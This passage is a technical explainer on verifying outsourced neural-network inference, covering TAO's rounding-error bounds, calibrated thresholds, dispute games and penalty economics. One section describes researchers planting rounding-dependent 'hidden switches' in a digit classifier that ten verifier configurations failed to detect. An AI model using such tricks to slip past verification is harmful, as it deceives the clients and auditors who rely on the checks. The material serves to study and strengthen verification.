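The same rules could carry error bounds from one operator to the next, all the way to the logits, but the tolerance would soon be too large to be useful. Suppose each output in a chain of matrix multiplications is a sum of 4,096 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 1/64 or −1/64. If the inputs are around 1 in size and the signs are random, the outputs are also around 1 in size. But the absolute values of the terms add up to about 64, so the probabilistic bound for the first multiplication is $64\times1.5\times10^{-5}$, or about 0.001.

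The worst-case bound for the next multiplication must allow for all 4,096 inputs being off by 0.001 in the most damaging direction, which multiplies the tolerance by 64, to 0.06. After the third multiplication, the tolerance is 4, four times the size of the numbers being checked. The models Yao and colleagues tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators.

They therefore compute each tolerance from scratch and treat the operator's inputs as exact. Such a tolerance can settle a disagreement only if the provider and the challenger agree on those inputs, so TAO first narrows a dispute to one operator.

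### Are the bounds sound?

Yao and colleagues call their theoretical bounds "sound by construction". A check that uses a sound bound would never reject an honest provider. The deterministic bound for a sum meets that standard if the arithmetic follows the rounding rule at the start of the derivation. The bounds that TAO uses in practice do not meet it, for several reasons.

The 99.93% guarantee applies to each output number separately. For an operator with 4,096 outputs, it would allow about 2.7 honestly computed outputs to exceed their tolerance on average, and in TAO's theoretical check a single one is enough to lose the dispute. The true rate should be much lower. For positive numbers of similar size with independent errors spread evenly between $-u$ and $u$, the tolerance is about twelve standard deviations from zero. A stricter guarantee would also require only a modest increase in $\lambda$.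 If the assumptions about the errors hold, raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 5.3 would bring the chance of any failure among 4,096 outputs below 1%, and raising it to 6.6 would do the same for ten million outputs.

TAO also applies the tolerance $\tau$ to the wrong pair of numbers, the provider's output and an FP32 reference run. The tolerance limits the distance between a computed result and the exact one, so two honestly computed results on opposite sides of the exact value can differ by up to $2\tau$. An FP64 (64-bit) reference would be close enough to the exact value for $\tau$ to be enough.

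Yao and colleagues ignore the rounding errors made while computing the tolerance. They do that arithmetic in FP64, whose unit roundoff is about 500 million times smaller than that of FP32, so the omission has little practical effect. A strict proof would need to round every tolerance upward and include the small second-order terms that the templates drop.

Very small numbers are another exception, because the rounding rule doesn't hold below FP32's normal range. If a score is 100 below the maximum, its exponential is about $4\times10^{-44}$, and neighbouring FP32 numbers there are about 4% apart. The template's tolerance is thousands of times smaller than that gap, so two honest runs could fail the check over a weight far too small to affect the model's answer. A fixed minimum tolerance would prevent this.

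### Tensor cores break the rounding rule

The assumption that every operation rounds to the nearest representable number is the furthest from ordinary practice. Providers usually serve language models in 16 bits or fewer on tensor cores, which cut off digits instead of rounding to nearest. Yao and colleagues instead tested TAO in FP32 with TF32 turned off. TF32 is a format with 11 significant binary digits that lets tensor cores process FP32 inputs faster.

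In *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) used an automated theorem prover to find inputs that reveal how tensor cores round. They found that tensor cores follow none of the IEEE 754 rounding modes. For example, when a tensor core from the Volta or Turing generation adds 2 and $-2^{-40}$, it returns 2 because it cuts off all the digits of the small number. Rounding towards zero, which earlier researchers had attributed to these chips, would give $2-2^{-23}$. NVIDIA's documentation, which they quote, leaves the order of accumulation and the rounding "unspecified".

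A verifier can still work out a worst case from the circuit widths that Khattak and Mikaitis measured. For 16-bit inputs, each shifted number can lose up to $2u$ times the largest number in the step on a V100, $u$ on an A100 and $u/2$ on an H100. Cutting the total back to FP32 can lose another $2u$. Since the chips add four, eight and sixteen products at a time, the maximum loss is $10u$ per step on all three. For a sum of 4,096 products, the worst cases are:

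| GPU | Steps | Largest error, as a multiple of $\sum\lvert x_i\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1,024 | $10{,}240u$ |
| A100 | 512 | $5{,}120u$ |
| H100 | 256 | $2{,}560u$ |

TAO's deterministic bound for the same sum is about $4{,}096u$, so it is still valid on the H100 but slightly too small on the A100 and 2.5 times too small on the V100. The probabilistic bound of $256u$ is not justified on any of the three GPUs, because cutting digits off positive numbers always makes them smaller. The errors therefore do not average to zero and can grow in proportion to $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$.

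The problem is much larger with 8-bit floating-point inputs. The dedicated circuits on the H100 and L40S keep only 13 binary digits after the point, so each shifted number can lose up to $2{,}048u$. The newer B200 keeps 25 digits, so a template for 8-bit models would need a separate constant for each chip.

*Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) adapts the theory to tensor cores by using one unit roundoff for the inputs and a smaller one for the running total. But it takes the precision of the total from NVIDIA's programming guide, and we can't tell from a format's number of digits whether the circuit rounds or truncates.

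### Soundness on paper and in deployment

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found a related weakness in verifiers, programs that prove safety properties of neural networks, for example that no small change to an image will alter its label. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the result of exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every result that the deployed network could produce. They prove that common verification methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

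One example adds 512 ones, then a large number $\omega$, then $-\omega$. In FP32, with $\omega=2^{24}$, adding from left to right gives 512. But $2^{24}+1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, so starting with $\omega$ and then adding the ones loses all of them, and the result is 0. A verifier that tracks rounding errors only along the left-to-right order will accept only 512.

Szász and colleagues used such sums as hidden switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version was 98.11% accurate when a GPU processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time. All ten verifier configurations they tested failed to detect both the switch based on the sum above and another that responded to the number format.

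TAO's deterministic bound passes this test because it covers every order of addition. It allows an error of about 1,026 for the sum above, while the actual error is at most 512. The probabilistic bound with $\lambda=4$ allows only about 181, so an honest provider whose kernel started with $\omega$ would fail the check. All 512 rounding errors have the same size and sign, which the independence assumption rules out.

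Trained weights are unlikely to contain such a sum by chance, and a client who picks a well-known open model has little reason to expect one. If someone planted one, even the deterministic bound would not protect the client, because it accepts both 0 and 512 as honest results.

Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment. Ideally, it would be deterministic, with known precision, rounding and order of addition. A verifier with this information could reproduce the provider's exact bits and would not need a tolerance.

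## Thresholds measured across GPUs

A verifier can also find a tolerance by running a model on several kinds of GPU and recording how far the results differ. Honest runs usually differ by far less than the rounding rules allow. Yao and colleagues call limits measured this way empirical thresholds, and TAO uses them alongside its worst-case bounds.

A single tolerance for every operator is simpler, but it can accept kernels that change a model's outputs. KernelBench, a benchmark for new GPU kernels, accepts a kernel if its outputs match a reference to within about $10^{-4}$ in FP32 or $10^{-2}$ in 16-bit formats. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, put 1,160 kernels that had passed this test into 13 real models. In 55% of 2,739 trials, at least one of the model's outputs changed. Accuracy usually stayed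 within half a percentage point, but in the worst case, the language model Gemma-4-E4B fell from 67.0% to 5.5% on a multiple-choice test.

The effect of an error also depends on which operator it occurs in. Wang and colleagues added errors of equal size to different operators of Gemma-4-12B. Errors in a normalization layer after attention changed 73.6% of the model's answers, while errors in the final layer, which computes the logits, changed none. TAO gives each operator its own thresholds, measured on the values that the operator handles in the real model.

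### Calibration, step by step

1. The model's owner picks a set of sample inputs and runs the whole model on each of them, on every type of GPU in the test, saving the output of every operator.
2. For each operator, input and pair of GPUs, the owner compares the two output tensors element by element. The absolute difference between elements $a$ and $b$ is $|a-b|$, and the relative difference is $|a-b|/(|a|+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
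3. The owner sorts the differences and records their percentiles: 0, 1, 5, 10 and so on in steps of five up to 95, then 99 and 100. If the value at the 90th percentile is $10^{-6}$, then 90% of the elements differ by $10^{-6}$ or less.
4. At each percentile, the owner keeps the largest value found for any pair of GPUs and any input.
5. The owner multiplies these values by a safety factor of 3.
6. The owner publishes the thresholds with the commitments to the weights and the network's structure, so that nobody can change them during a dispute.

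For absolute differences, the threshold of operator $i$ at percentile $p$ is

$$\tau_i(p) = 3\,\max_{j,k,s}\ \mathrm{Percentile}_p\big(|y_i^{(j,s)}-y_i^{(k,s)}|\big)$$

where $y_i^{(j,s)}$ is the operator's output on GPU $j$ for input $s$. Yao and colleagues used 50 inputs per model and four types of GPU (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). Four GPUs make six pairs, so each threshold is three times the largest of 300 measurements. The record is small. Each operator needs 23 absolute and 23 relative thresholds, which for 5,000 operators comes to less than a megabyte.

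Absolute and relative differences make up for each other's weaknesses. An absolute error of 0.00001 is harmless in a value of 50 but large in a value of 0.00002, and a relative threshold distinguishes the two cases. But relative differences become huge when a value is close to zero, so the relative thresholds at the highest percentiles are probably loose, and the check has to rely on the absolute thresholds there.

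Because the first step runs the whole model, an operator's inputs already differ slightly between GPUs, and its thresholds include that difference. Once a dispute has narrowed to one operator and both sides agree on its inputs, honest outputs should differ by less, so the thresholds are looser than they need to be.

### Testing an output against a profile

To test a provider's output, the challenger runs the same operators, computes the percentiles of the differences and divides each percentile by its threshold. If any ratio is above 1, the output fails.

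Suppose an operator outputs 11 numbers, and a check uses only three percentiles of the absolute differences between the provider's output and the challenger's: the 50th (the sixth smallest difference), the 90th (the tenth smallest) and the 100th (the largest). In units of $10^{-6}$, an honest provider's differences might be 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 15. A second provider ran something else, and all 11 of its numbers are off by 5. A third provider's differences are the same as the first's, except that the last is 30.

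| Percentile | Threshold | First provider | Second provider | Third provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 3 | 2 | **5** | 2 |
| 90th | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 100th | 24 | 15 | 5 | **30** |

The first provider passes, with a highest ratio of 0.67. The second fails at the 50th percentile, although its largest error is smaller than the honest provider's, so a check of only the largest error would have accepted it. The third fails because of a single number.

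A separate threshold for each element would be stricter, but the size of a tensor depends on the input. If an operator outputs 4,096 numbers per token, a prompt of 20 tokens gives 81,920 numbers and a prompt of 500 tokens gives about two million. Calibrating on prompts of up to 200 tokens would give no thresholds for the 300th token. Percentiles can be computed for a tensor of any size, so one profile can cover every prompt.

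The sample inputs should still be about as long as the ones that customers send. A longer text produces more differences, and the largest of two million will usually be larger than the largest of 82,000. Attention also adds up more terms in a longer text.

### How large the measured differences are

Yao and colleagues measured differences on three models in FP32 and compared them with the worst-case bounds:

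| Model | Measured differences | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classification) | at most $10^{-6}$ for 80% of operators | around $10^{-3}$ for 69% of operators |
| Qwen3-8B (text generation) | mostly $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | mostly $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| ResNet-152 (image recognition) | around $10^{-5}$ | around $10^{-5}$, with some much larger |

For the two language models, both transformers (networks built around attention), the reported gap is a factor of 100 to 1,000. The safety factor loosens the thresholds slightly, leaving them roughly 30 to 300 times tighter than the bounds. Measuring tightens the thresholds much less for ResNet-152.

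Cooper and colleagues independently found similar values. In the seven matrix multiplications they compared across three GPUs, the largest differences were between $2.7\times10^{-7}$ and $4.9\times10^{-6}$ times the output's scale.

The differences also stayed about the same size from the first layers to the last, apart from isolated spikes. Real errors mostly cancel instead of accumulating from one operator to the next as worst-case bounds do, so thresholds measured deep in a network can be as tight as those near the start.

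### How far 50 inputs and 1,000 honest runs go

To check whether 50 inputs were enough, Yao and colleagues tracked the median of each operator's measurements as they added inputs. For at least 90% of operators, the median moved by no more than 5% over the last ten inputs, and leaving out any single input changed it by no more than 2%. The medians of successive groups of ten inputs varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 11%.

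These figures show that 50 inputs are enough to estimate a typical difference well. But the thresholds depend on the largest difference, and the published figures cover only the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles. They also don't cover the least stable tenth of the operators, which amounts to 100 to 500 operators in models of this size.

The safety factor is needed because the largest of 50 measurements is not a very safe limit. For a given operator, percentile and pair of GPUs, a 51st input of the same kind has a one in 51 chance of producing a larger value.

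As a more direct test, Yao and colleagues ran 1,000 honest inputs per model through the whole procedure and counted false disputes. There were none, whether they multiplied the measured values by 3, 2 or 1. The result at 1 is better than the one in 51 figure might suggest, for two likely reasons. The thresholds come from whichever of the six GPU pairs differed most, while a dispute involves only one pair. A challenger also opens a dispute only if the model's final output exceeds its thresholds, so exceeding a threshold in the middle of the network doesn't start one by itself.

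Seeing no failures in 1,000 honest runs puts a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the true failure rate for each model. If honest runs fail independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%.

For a service with a million requests a day, that limit would allow up to 3,000 false disputes a day if challengers checked every request, or 150 if they checked 5% of them. The true number may be far lower, but showing with the same confidence that fewer than one honest run in a million fails would take about three million runs without a failure.

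The limit also applies only to requests like those tested, run on the same GPUs and software. A driver update that pushed one operator over its threshold could make nearly all of an honest provider's requests fail at once.

### New GPUs and new software

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds must be updated and validated for each new device or kernel. They call this "calibration churn" and consider it a minor limitation, though they are working on a faster procedure.

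It may be more than minor, because the calibration varies the GPU, while honest providers also differ in other ways, such as the attention kernel and library version, which Cankaya found to matter. A calibration that uses the same kernel and library version on all four GPUs doesn't measure the effect of either.

Two GPUs can also agree by chance. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, the A100 and H100 gave identical bits for three of the seven matrix multiplications, apparently because NVIDIA's library chose the same kernel for both. The L40S result differed from at least one of the other two in all seven. For those three multiplications, a calibration on only the A100 and H100 would have found no rounding difference, so a threshold of three times the measured difference would have been zero and would not have allowed for the L40S's difference.

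One remedy is to calibrate on more GPUs, kernels and library versions, but this can loosen the thresholds and never tighten them, because each threshold is a maximum. If one unusual GPU raised a threshold, a dishonest provider with an ordinary GPU could deviate further without being caught. The owner could avoid this by publishing separate thresholds for each pair of configurations, since TAO's commitment already records the provider's device and kernel versions. However, a provider could then claim to use whichever device has the loosest thresholds.

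TAO also calls for providers to use settings that make NVIDIA's libraries give repeatable results on a given machine. These settings slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3% in a test on 100 inputs, but they add to what a provider can misconfigure.

### Who measures the thresholds

A model's owner that also sells inference has an interest in where the thresholds are set. Loose thresholds would let it serve a cheaper version of its own model, and very tight ones could get its competitors penalised. Yao and colleagues assume that only the provider may be dishonest. They add that calibration happens once and that others can easily check it afterwards.

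That check requires access to the same types of GPU but little computing time, because 50 inputs on four GPUs take 200 runs. Different sample inputs would give somewhat different maxima, so the owner should publish its inputs and software versions as well as the thresholds. An owner who wanted loose thresholds could still choose inputs that cause unusually large errors. A second calibration with ordinary inputs would expose this if the published thresholds were many times larger than the new ones.

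### From FP32 to the formats providers use

TAO's FP32 measurements do not cover the 16-bit and 8-bit formats that most providers use. Yao and colleagues state that most optimizations are compatible with TAO. The calibration procedure works for any format, but it has to be repeated for the provider's format. When Du and colleagues ran the same bfloat16 weights with bfloat16 arithmetic and again with FP32 arithmetic, only 42% of the answers matched. A verifier that used FP32 to check a bfloat16 provider would therefore reject a lot of honest work.

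Thresholds measured in bfloat16 are less certain to be tight enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that recomputes blocks of several layers and compares the results with values the provider recorded. In bfloat16, errors from honest recomputation were about as large as some deliberate changes that alter a model's output, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. Errors in FP32 were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the paper recommends FP32 as the minimum precision for checking inference. A provider that followed this advice would give up much of the speed and memory savings of 16-bit formats. TAO might do better in bfloat16 because it can check one operator at a time, and errors grow with the length of the block.

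Even a single operator can be difficult to check in a coarse format. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) studied matrix multiplications on 8-bit integers. The GPU adds these products exactly, so the order of addition has no effect, and honest kernels can differ only when they rescale the total and round it to bfloat16. Their results can therefore be neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, so a tolerance must allow a difference of at least one step. Chen planted five kinds of rounding fault in the layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Four of them went undetected in all 4,704 trials because they never changed a result by more than one step.

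A percentile profile might catch some of these faults, because it measures how many elements changed as well as by how much. But its safety factor works better for errors that vary smoothly than for errors that come in steps. If honest runs of an operator differ in only 3% of elements, every threshold up to the 95th percentile is zero, and multiplying it by three doesn't change it. An honest run with differences in 6% of elements would then fail. A bfloat16 version of TAO would need a margin for the share of elements that differ as well as for the size of the differences.

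### Near-ties between tokens

Thresholds work for tensors, but a language model's final output is a token, which either matches another token or doesn't. Honest runs can still produce different tokens when two logits are nearly tied. TAO's false-positive test gives little information about this because Qwen3-8B predicted only the next token, while a customer may ask for thousands. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a few of the long answers differed between configurations even in FP32.

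Yao and colleagues propose that the parties commit in advance to a tie-break rule. For example, the rule might select the token with the lower number in the vocabulary when the gap between the top two logits is below 0.001. On its own, this only moves the possible disagreement to the threshold. If the provider calculates a gap of 0.0009 and the verifier 0.0011, they disagree about whether the rule applies.

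The rule works if both parties apply it to the same logits. Yao and colleagues outline an extension of TAO to text generation in which the provider commits to its logits at every step. The verifier can test those logits against the thresholds and then apply the rule to those same logits, which leaves only one correct token. The verifier continues from that token, so a near-tie no longer makes the two runs produce different texts. The provider still has some influence over near-ties because it can shift its logits slightly within the tolerance.

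## Settling disputes by narrowing them to one operator

TAO's bounds and thresholds can settle a disagreement about one operator if both sides agree on its inputs. But a language model has thousands of operators, and a client who doubts an answer doesn't know which one to check. Protocols called dispute games find the disputed operator. They build on refereed delegation, which the cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed for ordinary computer programs.

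*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the original setting, in which a client gives the same program to several providers and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. If two providers start from the same state but finish with different results, there must be a first step where they agree on the state before it but not after it. The referee finds that step and runs only that step. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be.

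Later systems made this cheaper by paying only one provider. In these "optimistic" protocols, the provider's result stands unless a challenger objects within a set period, and the search for the disputed operator begins only after an objection.

### Truebit's search through a computation

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) presents Truebit, a system designed for Ethereum, a blockchain that can run small programs called smart contracts. Every computer on the network repeats every step of a smart contract, which makes large computations impractical. In Truebit, a provider runs the computation elsewhere, and the network only settles disputes about the result.

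The provider runs the program on a simple simulated computer, or virtual machine. In a dispute, it publishes Merkle roots of the machine's full state at $c$ evenly spaced points. The challenger names the first root that differs from its own, and the next round covers only the steps between the last matching state and that root. A computation of $t$ instructions takes about $\log t/\log c$ rounds, so a billion instructions take 30 rounds with two roots per round and nine rounds with ten. When one disputed instruction remains, the provider reveals the few pieces of data that the instruction uses, with Merkle proofs, and the network runs it. A party that misses a deadline loses.

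### From instructions to operators

Virtual machines of this kind can't use a GPU or even several processor cores, which makes them very slow for neural networks. In *Agatha*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured an average slowdown of 620 times on three image-recognition models. Agatha lets the provider run the network normally, which added only 3% to the running time. In a dispute, it searches the graph of operators instead of a list of instructions.

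Once Agatha has found the disputed operator, it breaks that operator into single additions and multiplications and searches those until the smart contract has to compute only one of them. Searching in two stages saves a great deal of memory because the parties write out the basic operations of only one operator. One run can contain 30 billion of these operations, and recording them all would take more than 600 gigabytes.

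*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) also searches the graph first, but then runs the disputed operator on a virtual machine and narrows the dispute to one instruction. The machine has 4 gigabytes of memory, but the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model takes up 26, so the machine loads data only when an instruction needs it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the machine must update a Merkle tree at every memory write and cannot work in parallel, which limits it on large matrix multiplications.

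Verde stops at the operator. It first compares hashes to find the training or inference step where two providers diverged. For that step, each provider sends one hash per operator, covering the operator's type, connections, inputs and outputs. The lists are short enough to send whole, so the referee simply looks for the first entry that differs. What happens next depends on the difference:

- If the providers describe different operators or connections, the referee checks them against the client's model.
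- If they claim different inputs, the referee traces the input to its source. This is either the agreed starting data or an earlier operator whose output both providers accept, so only the honest provider can prove its claim.
- If they differ only in the output, the referee runs the operator on the agreed inputs.

Running one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model. Allen and colleagues consider that too much for a smart contract, and Arun and colleagues leave to future work a version for Ethereum, which has no built-in floating-point arithmetic. If all the providers are dishonest, the referee rejects all but one and accepts a wrong result from the last.

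### Why rounding differences break an exact search

All these searches require every step to have exactly one correct output for a given input, a condition that Zheng and colleagues state. Ordinary software doesn't meet it. The researchers ran one matrix multiplication on the same inputs with five programs on the same processor and got five different results. One of the programs, PyTorch, also gave five different results on five processor set-ups, three of which were the same chip with different numbers of cores in use.

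Suppose an honest provider uses an A100 and an honest challenger uses an L40S. Their results may differ in the last bit at the first matrix multiplication. The hashes then differ, the search stops there, and the referee repeats the multiplication on a third machine. The referee's result may match either party's or neither, so an honest party could lose its deposit.

An exact search could also benefit a dishonest provider. If the provider tampered with the 1,237th operator, the search would end at a harmless rounding difference near the start of the network, before reaching that operator.

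The earlier systems avoid this by making honest runs identical. Truebit's virtual machine excludes floating-point arithmetic. opML uses fixed-point numbers and a software library for floating-point arithmetic, Agatha fixes the order of every sum, and Verde uses its own library of reproducible operators.

Zheng and colleagues rejected a tolerance because the error in some operators has no fixed limit. For example, the reciprocal of 0.001 is 1,000, while the reciprocal of 0.001001 is about 999, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1. TAO's final check avoids this problem because both sides use exactly the same inputs. Its search is still partly exposed because it relies on differences measured on sample inputs, and a customer's input that produces an unusually small divisor could push an honest run over a threshold.

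### A TAO dispute, step by step

Suppose a model has 2,000 operators, and the provider computed operator 1,237, a matrix multiplication, with 4-bit weights instead of the agreed ones. TAO divides the disputed part of the network into $N$ slices in each round. With $N=12$, the dispute goes as follows:

1. **Commitment.** The model's owner has already published Merkle roots for the weights, the operators and the thresholds. The provider returns its answer and publishes its commitment $C_0$, which opens the challenge window.
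2. **Challenge.** A challenger runs the model on the same input and gets an output that differs by more than the thresholds allow. It opens a dispute, and a coordinator freezes the provider's deposit.
3. **Partition.** The provider cuts the 2,000 operators into 12 consecutive slices of 166 or 167. For each slice, it publishes hashes of the tensors that enter and leave, with Merkle proofs that the weights and operators belong to the agreed model.
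4. **Selection.** The challenger recomputes the slices and names the first one whose outgoing tensors exceed their thresholds. Here that is the eighth slice, which holds operators 1,170 to 1,336. By naming it, the challenger accepts the seven earlier slices and the tensors that enter the eighth.
5. **Repetition.** The second round narrows the dispute to operators 1,226 to 1,239, and the third to operator 1,237.
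6. **Final check.** The challenger recomputes operator 1,237 from the agreed inputs. If any number is off by more than the worst-case bound, the provider must prove to the coordinator that all its numbers are within the bound, and it loses if it cannot. If every number is within the bound, a committee decides. Each member runs the operator and compares the differences with the thresholds, and the majority wins.

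Yao and colleagues expect that swapped models and undeclared quantization will usually produce outputs far outside the worst-case bound, so disputes over them would probably not need a committee.

In a graph of this size, three rounds are enough for about three quarters of the operators, and the rest need a fourth. With $N=2$, the search takes up to 11 rounds, because $2^{11}$ is 2,048. Tests on BERT-large were consistent with this, averaging about 11 rounds at $N=2$ and about three at $N=12$. Yao and colleagues recommend between 8 and 12 slices, since more slices make the proofs larger without saving much time.

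TAO moves more data than Verde because its challenger has to measure differences, which requires the provider's actual tensors at the end of each slice. Verde's referee needs only hashes until the last step. If each slice ends with an operator that outputs 4,096 FP32 numbers per token, a 1,000-token text produces about 16 megabytes per slice, or roughly 200 megabytes for 12 slices. The published dispute times leave out network delays.

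For generated text, Yao and colleagues propose searching first for the earliest wrong token and then for the faulty operator within the step that produced it. The client could treat the tokens before the wrong token as final while the dispute continues.

### What a dispute costs

With $N=2$, the challenger's arithmetic during a dispute equaled 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes (complete runs of the network) across four models. A figure near one is expected because running half the network, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on adds up to about one full run. The exact figure depends on which slices contain the operators that need the most computation. The challenger must also run the whole model beforehand to find the discrepancy, so its total is roughly 1.4 to 2.2 passes.

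Yao and colleagues used smart contracts on an Ethereum test network as the coordinator. Each dispute used about 2 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for work. A simple payment uses 21,000 gas, so a dispute costs as much as about 95 payments, similar to Agatha's worst case of 86. Their figures for the four models imply that each extra round adds about 89,000 gas and that roughly half the total does not depend on the number of rounds.

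The price of gas varies, but if ether cost $3,000 and each unit of gas cost a billionth of an ether, a dispute would cost $6, hundreds of times more than a typical answer from a language model. TAO does not need a blockchain, though. A coordinator that both sides trust could keep the same records for almost nothing.

### Verde in production

According to *Verde Verification System In Production*, Gensyn, the company that developed Verde, uses it in Judge to let outsiders verify the judgements that models make for a prediction market. Two providers run each task with the reproducible operators, and a dispute begins if their outputs differ. In Gensyn's earlier announcement, *Verde*, the referee can be either a smart contract or a jury of verifiers.

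Running every task twice at least doubles the computation. Gensyn describes how a verifier can instead check a finished answer in a single prefill pass, which works only if the software produces the same bits in prefill as in decode. For training, a verifier can rerun one randomly chosen stretch between two saved checkpoints. Gensyn gives no figures for disputes, costs or dishonest providers caught, so outsiders cannot yet tell how well Verde works under attack.

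### Penalties that make cheating unprofitable

A dispute game deters cheating only if losing costs more than cheating saves. In TAO, providers and challengers both pay deposits, and the loser of a dispute forfeits a penalty $S$. Suppose the provider earns $R$ for a request that costs $C$ to compute honestly and $C'$ with a smaller model. Let $d$ be the probability that a cheating provider is caught and penalised, and $\varepsilon_2$ the probability that an honest one is penalised by mistake. The expected profits are

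$$u_{\text{honest}} = R - C - \varepsilon_2 S, \qquad u_{\text{cheat}} = R - C' - dS$$

Honesty pays better when $R - C - \varepsilon_2 S > R - C' - dS$. Moving the penalty terms to one side gives $(d-\varepsilon_2)S > C-C'$, so if $d$ is larger than $\varepsilon_2$, the condition is

$$S > \frac{C-C'}{d-\varepsilon_2}$$

The value of $d$ is $(\phi+\phi_{ch})(1-\varepsilon_1)$, where $\phi$ is the share of requests that random audits cover, $\phi_{ch}$ is the further share that volunteers challenge, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the probability that a check misses cheating.

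Suppose an honest answer costs 1 cent to compute and a smaller model's answer costs 0.2 cents. Audits cover 3% of requests and volunteers another 2%, checks miss 10% of cheating, and $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.1%. Then $d$ is 0.045, and the penalty must exceed $0.8/0.044$, or about 18 cents. An honest provider would lose an average of 0.018 cents per request to mistaken penalties, which it would have to add to its price.

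The formula behaves oddly when checks are rare. If only 0.1% of requests were checked, $d$ would be 0.0009, which is less than $\varepsilon_2$, and no penalty would be large enough. This happens because the formula applies $\varepsilon_2$ to every request, even though a mistaken penalty normally requires someone to check first. If $\varepsilon_2$ is the error rate of a check, it should be multiplied by the share of requests checked:

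$$S > \frac{C-C'}{(\phi+\phi_{ch})(1-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)}$$

In the same example, a penalty of about $8.90 would then be enough.

Both versions assume that a provider cheats only to save on computing. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe someone who stands to lose 1,000 ether when a contract pays out. That person could act as the provider, submit a wrong answer and give up a deposit of 10 ether to delay the payment. The penalty therefore has to reflect what a wrong answer could be worth to the provider, which the client may know better than the protocol's designers.

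### Who has a reason to check

Yao and colleagues also require challenges to pay. If a successful challenger receives a share $\alpha_{ch}$ of the penalty and spends $C_{ch}$ on checking, their condition is

$$S > \frac{C_{ch}}{\alpha_{ch}(1-\varepsilon_1)}$$

This makes it profitable to challenge a provider that has cheated, but a challenger has to run the model to find out whether the provider did. If one answer in 1,000 is false, the challenger pays for about 1,000 runs to find a false one. The condition also leaves out the deposit that an honest challenger loses if a false answer passes the final check.

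Verifiers have less reason to check for cheating when fewer providers cheat, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. In a simple game between one provider and one verifier, Conway and colleagues show that neither side settles on a fixed choice. The provider cheats with probability $C/(R+L)$, where $C$ is the cost of checking, $R$ is the verifier's reward for catching a cheat, and $L$ is its loss if the cheat succeeds. If checking costs 1 cent and $R+L$ is 1 dollar, the provider cheats 1% of the time. A larger reward lowers that rate but never brings it to zero.

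opML and Agatha nevertheless assume that at least one honest verifier checks every result. If half of all verifiers are dishonest, a random group of ten contains at least one honest member with a probability of 99.9%. But an honest verifier who doesn't bother to check is no help, and Teutsch and Reitwießner call it unrealistic to expect anyone to keep checking without pay.

Truebit therefore plants errors. In about one task in a thousand, it instructs the provider to submit a wrong answer, and verifiers who report it share a large jackpot. Verifiers can't tell which tasks contain a planted error, so they have a reason to check them all. The client pays for this through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the task. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes instead that several chosen providers do each task, and that each proves it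 worked independently by mixing a secret into the record of its computation.

opML tests whether verifiers are paying attention. Before revealing its result, the provider publishes a hash of it. Each verifier then hashes its own address together with the result it computed, and must respond if the hash falls below a set value. A verifier that skipped the work can't tell whether it has to respond, and pays a fine if it fails to. Checking is worthwhile when the fine times the chance of having to respond exceeds the cost of running the model.

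Conway and colleagues calculate that this would add $0.002 to a request that costs $0.001 to compute. That would triple the cost of the request, though they describe the added cost as very low. The method also relies on hashes, and therefore on identical bits, so TAO could not adopt it unchanged.

### Random audits

TAO relies partly on volunteers, but its coordinator also picks requests at random for a committee to audit. Clients' fees pay for these audits. Proof of sampling, a 2024 protocol, likewise combines random checks with penalties that make honesty the most profitable strategy.

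If a provider misreports a share $p$ of its work and an auditor checks $k$ randomly chosen items, the probability of finding at least one false item is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

because each item is honest with probability $1-p$. With 3,200 samples, an auditor catches a provider that misreports 0.1% of its work with a probability of 0.96. The provider's total amount of work makes no difference, so 3,200 samples are enough for a million requests or a billion.

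The formula assumes that a check never makes a mistake. If the auditor uses a tolerance and the check wrongly flags 0.1% of honest items, 3,200 samples from an honest provider would also produce at least one flag with a probability of 0.96. The auditor would have to count flags and look for an excess over the expected 3.2, which takes many more samples. Exact recomputation does not have this problem, and Cankaya describes its result as a simple pass or fail.

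Far fewer audits are enough if the aim is only to make cheating unprofitable. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), a provider's unpaid earnings serve as its deposit. If the system holds each payment for seven days, a provider that completes 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 payments at stake. It loses all of them if it is caught cheating, and gains at most one payment by cheating on a job. If an audit detects cheating 90% of the time, checking one job in 12,600 removes the profit. Lin and Zhang double that rate for safety, which comes to one audit about every three days. A busier provider doesn't need more frequent audits, because its stake grows with its workload.

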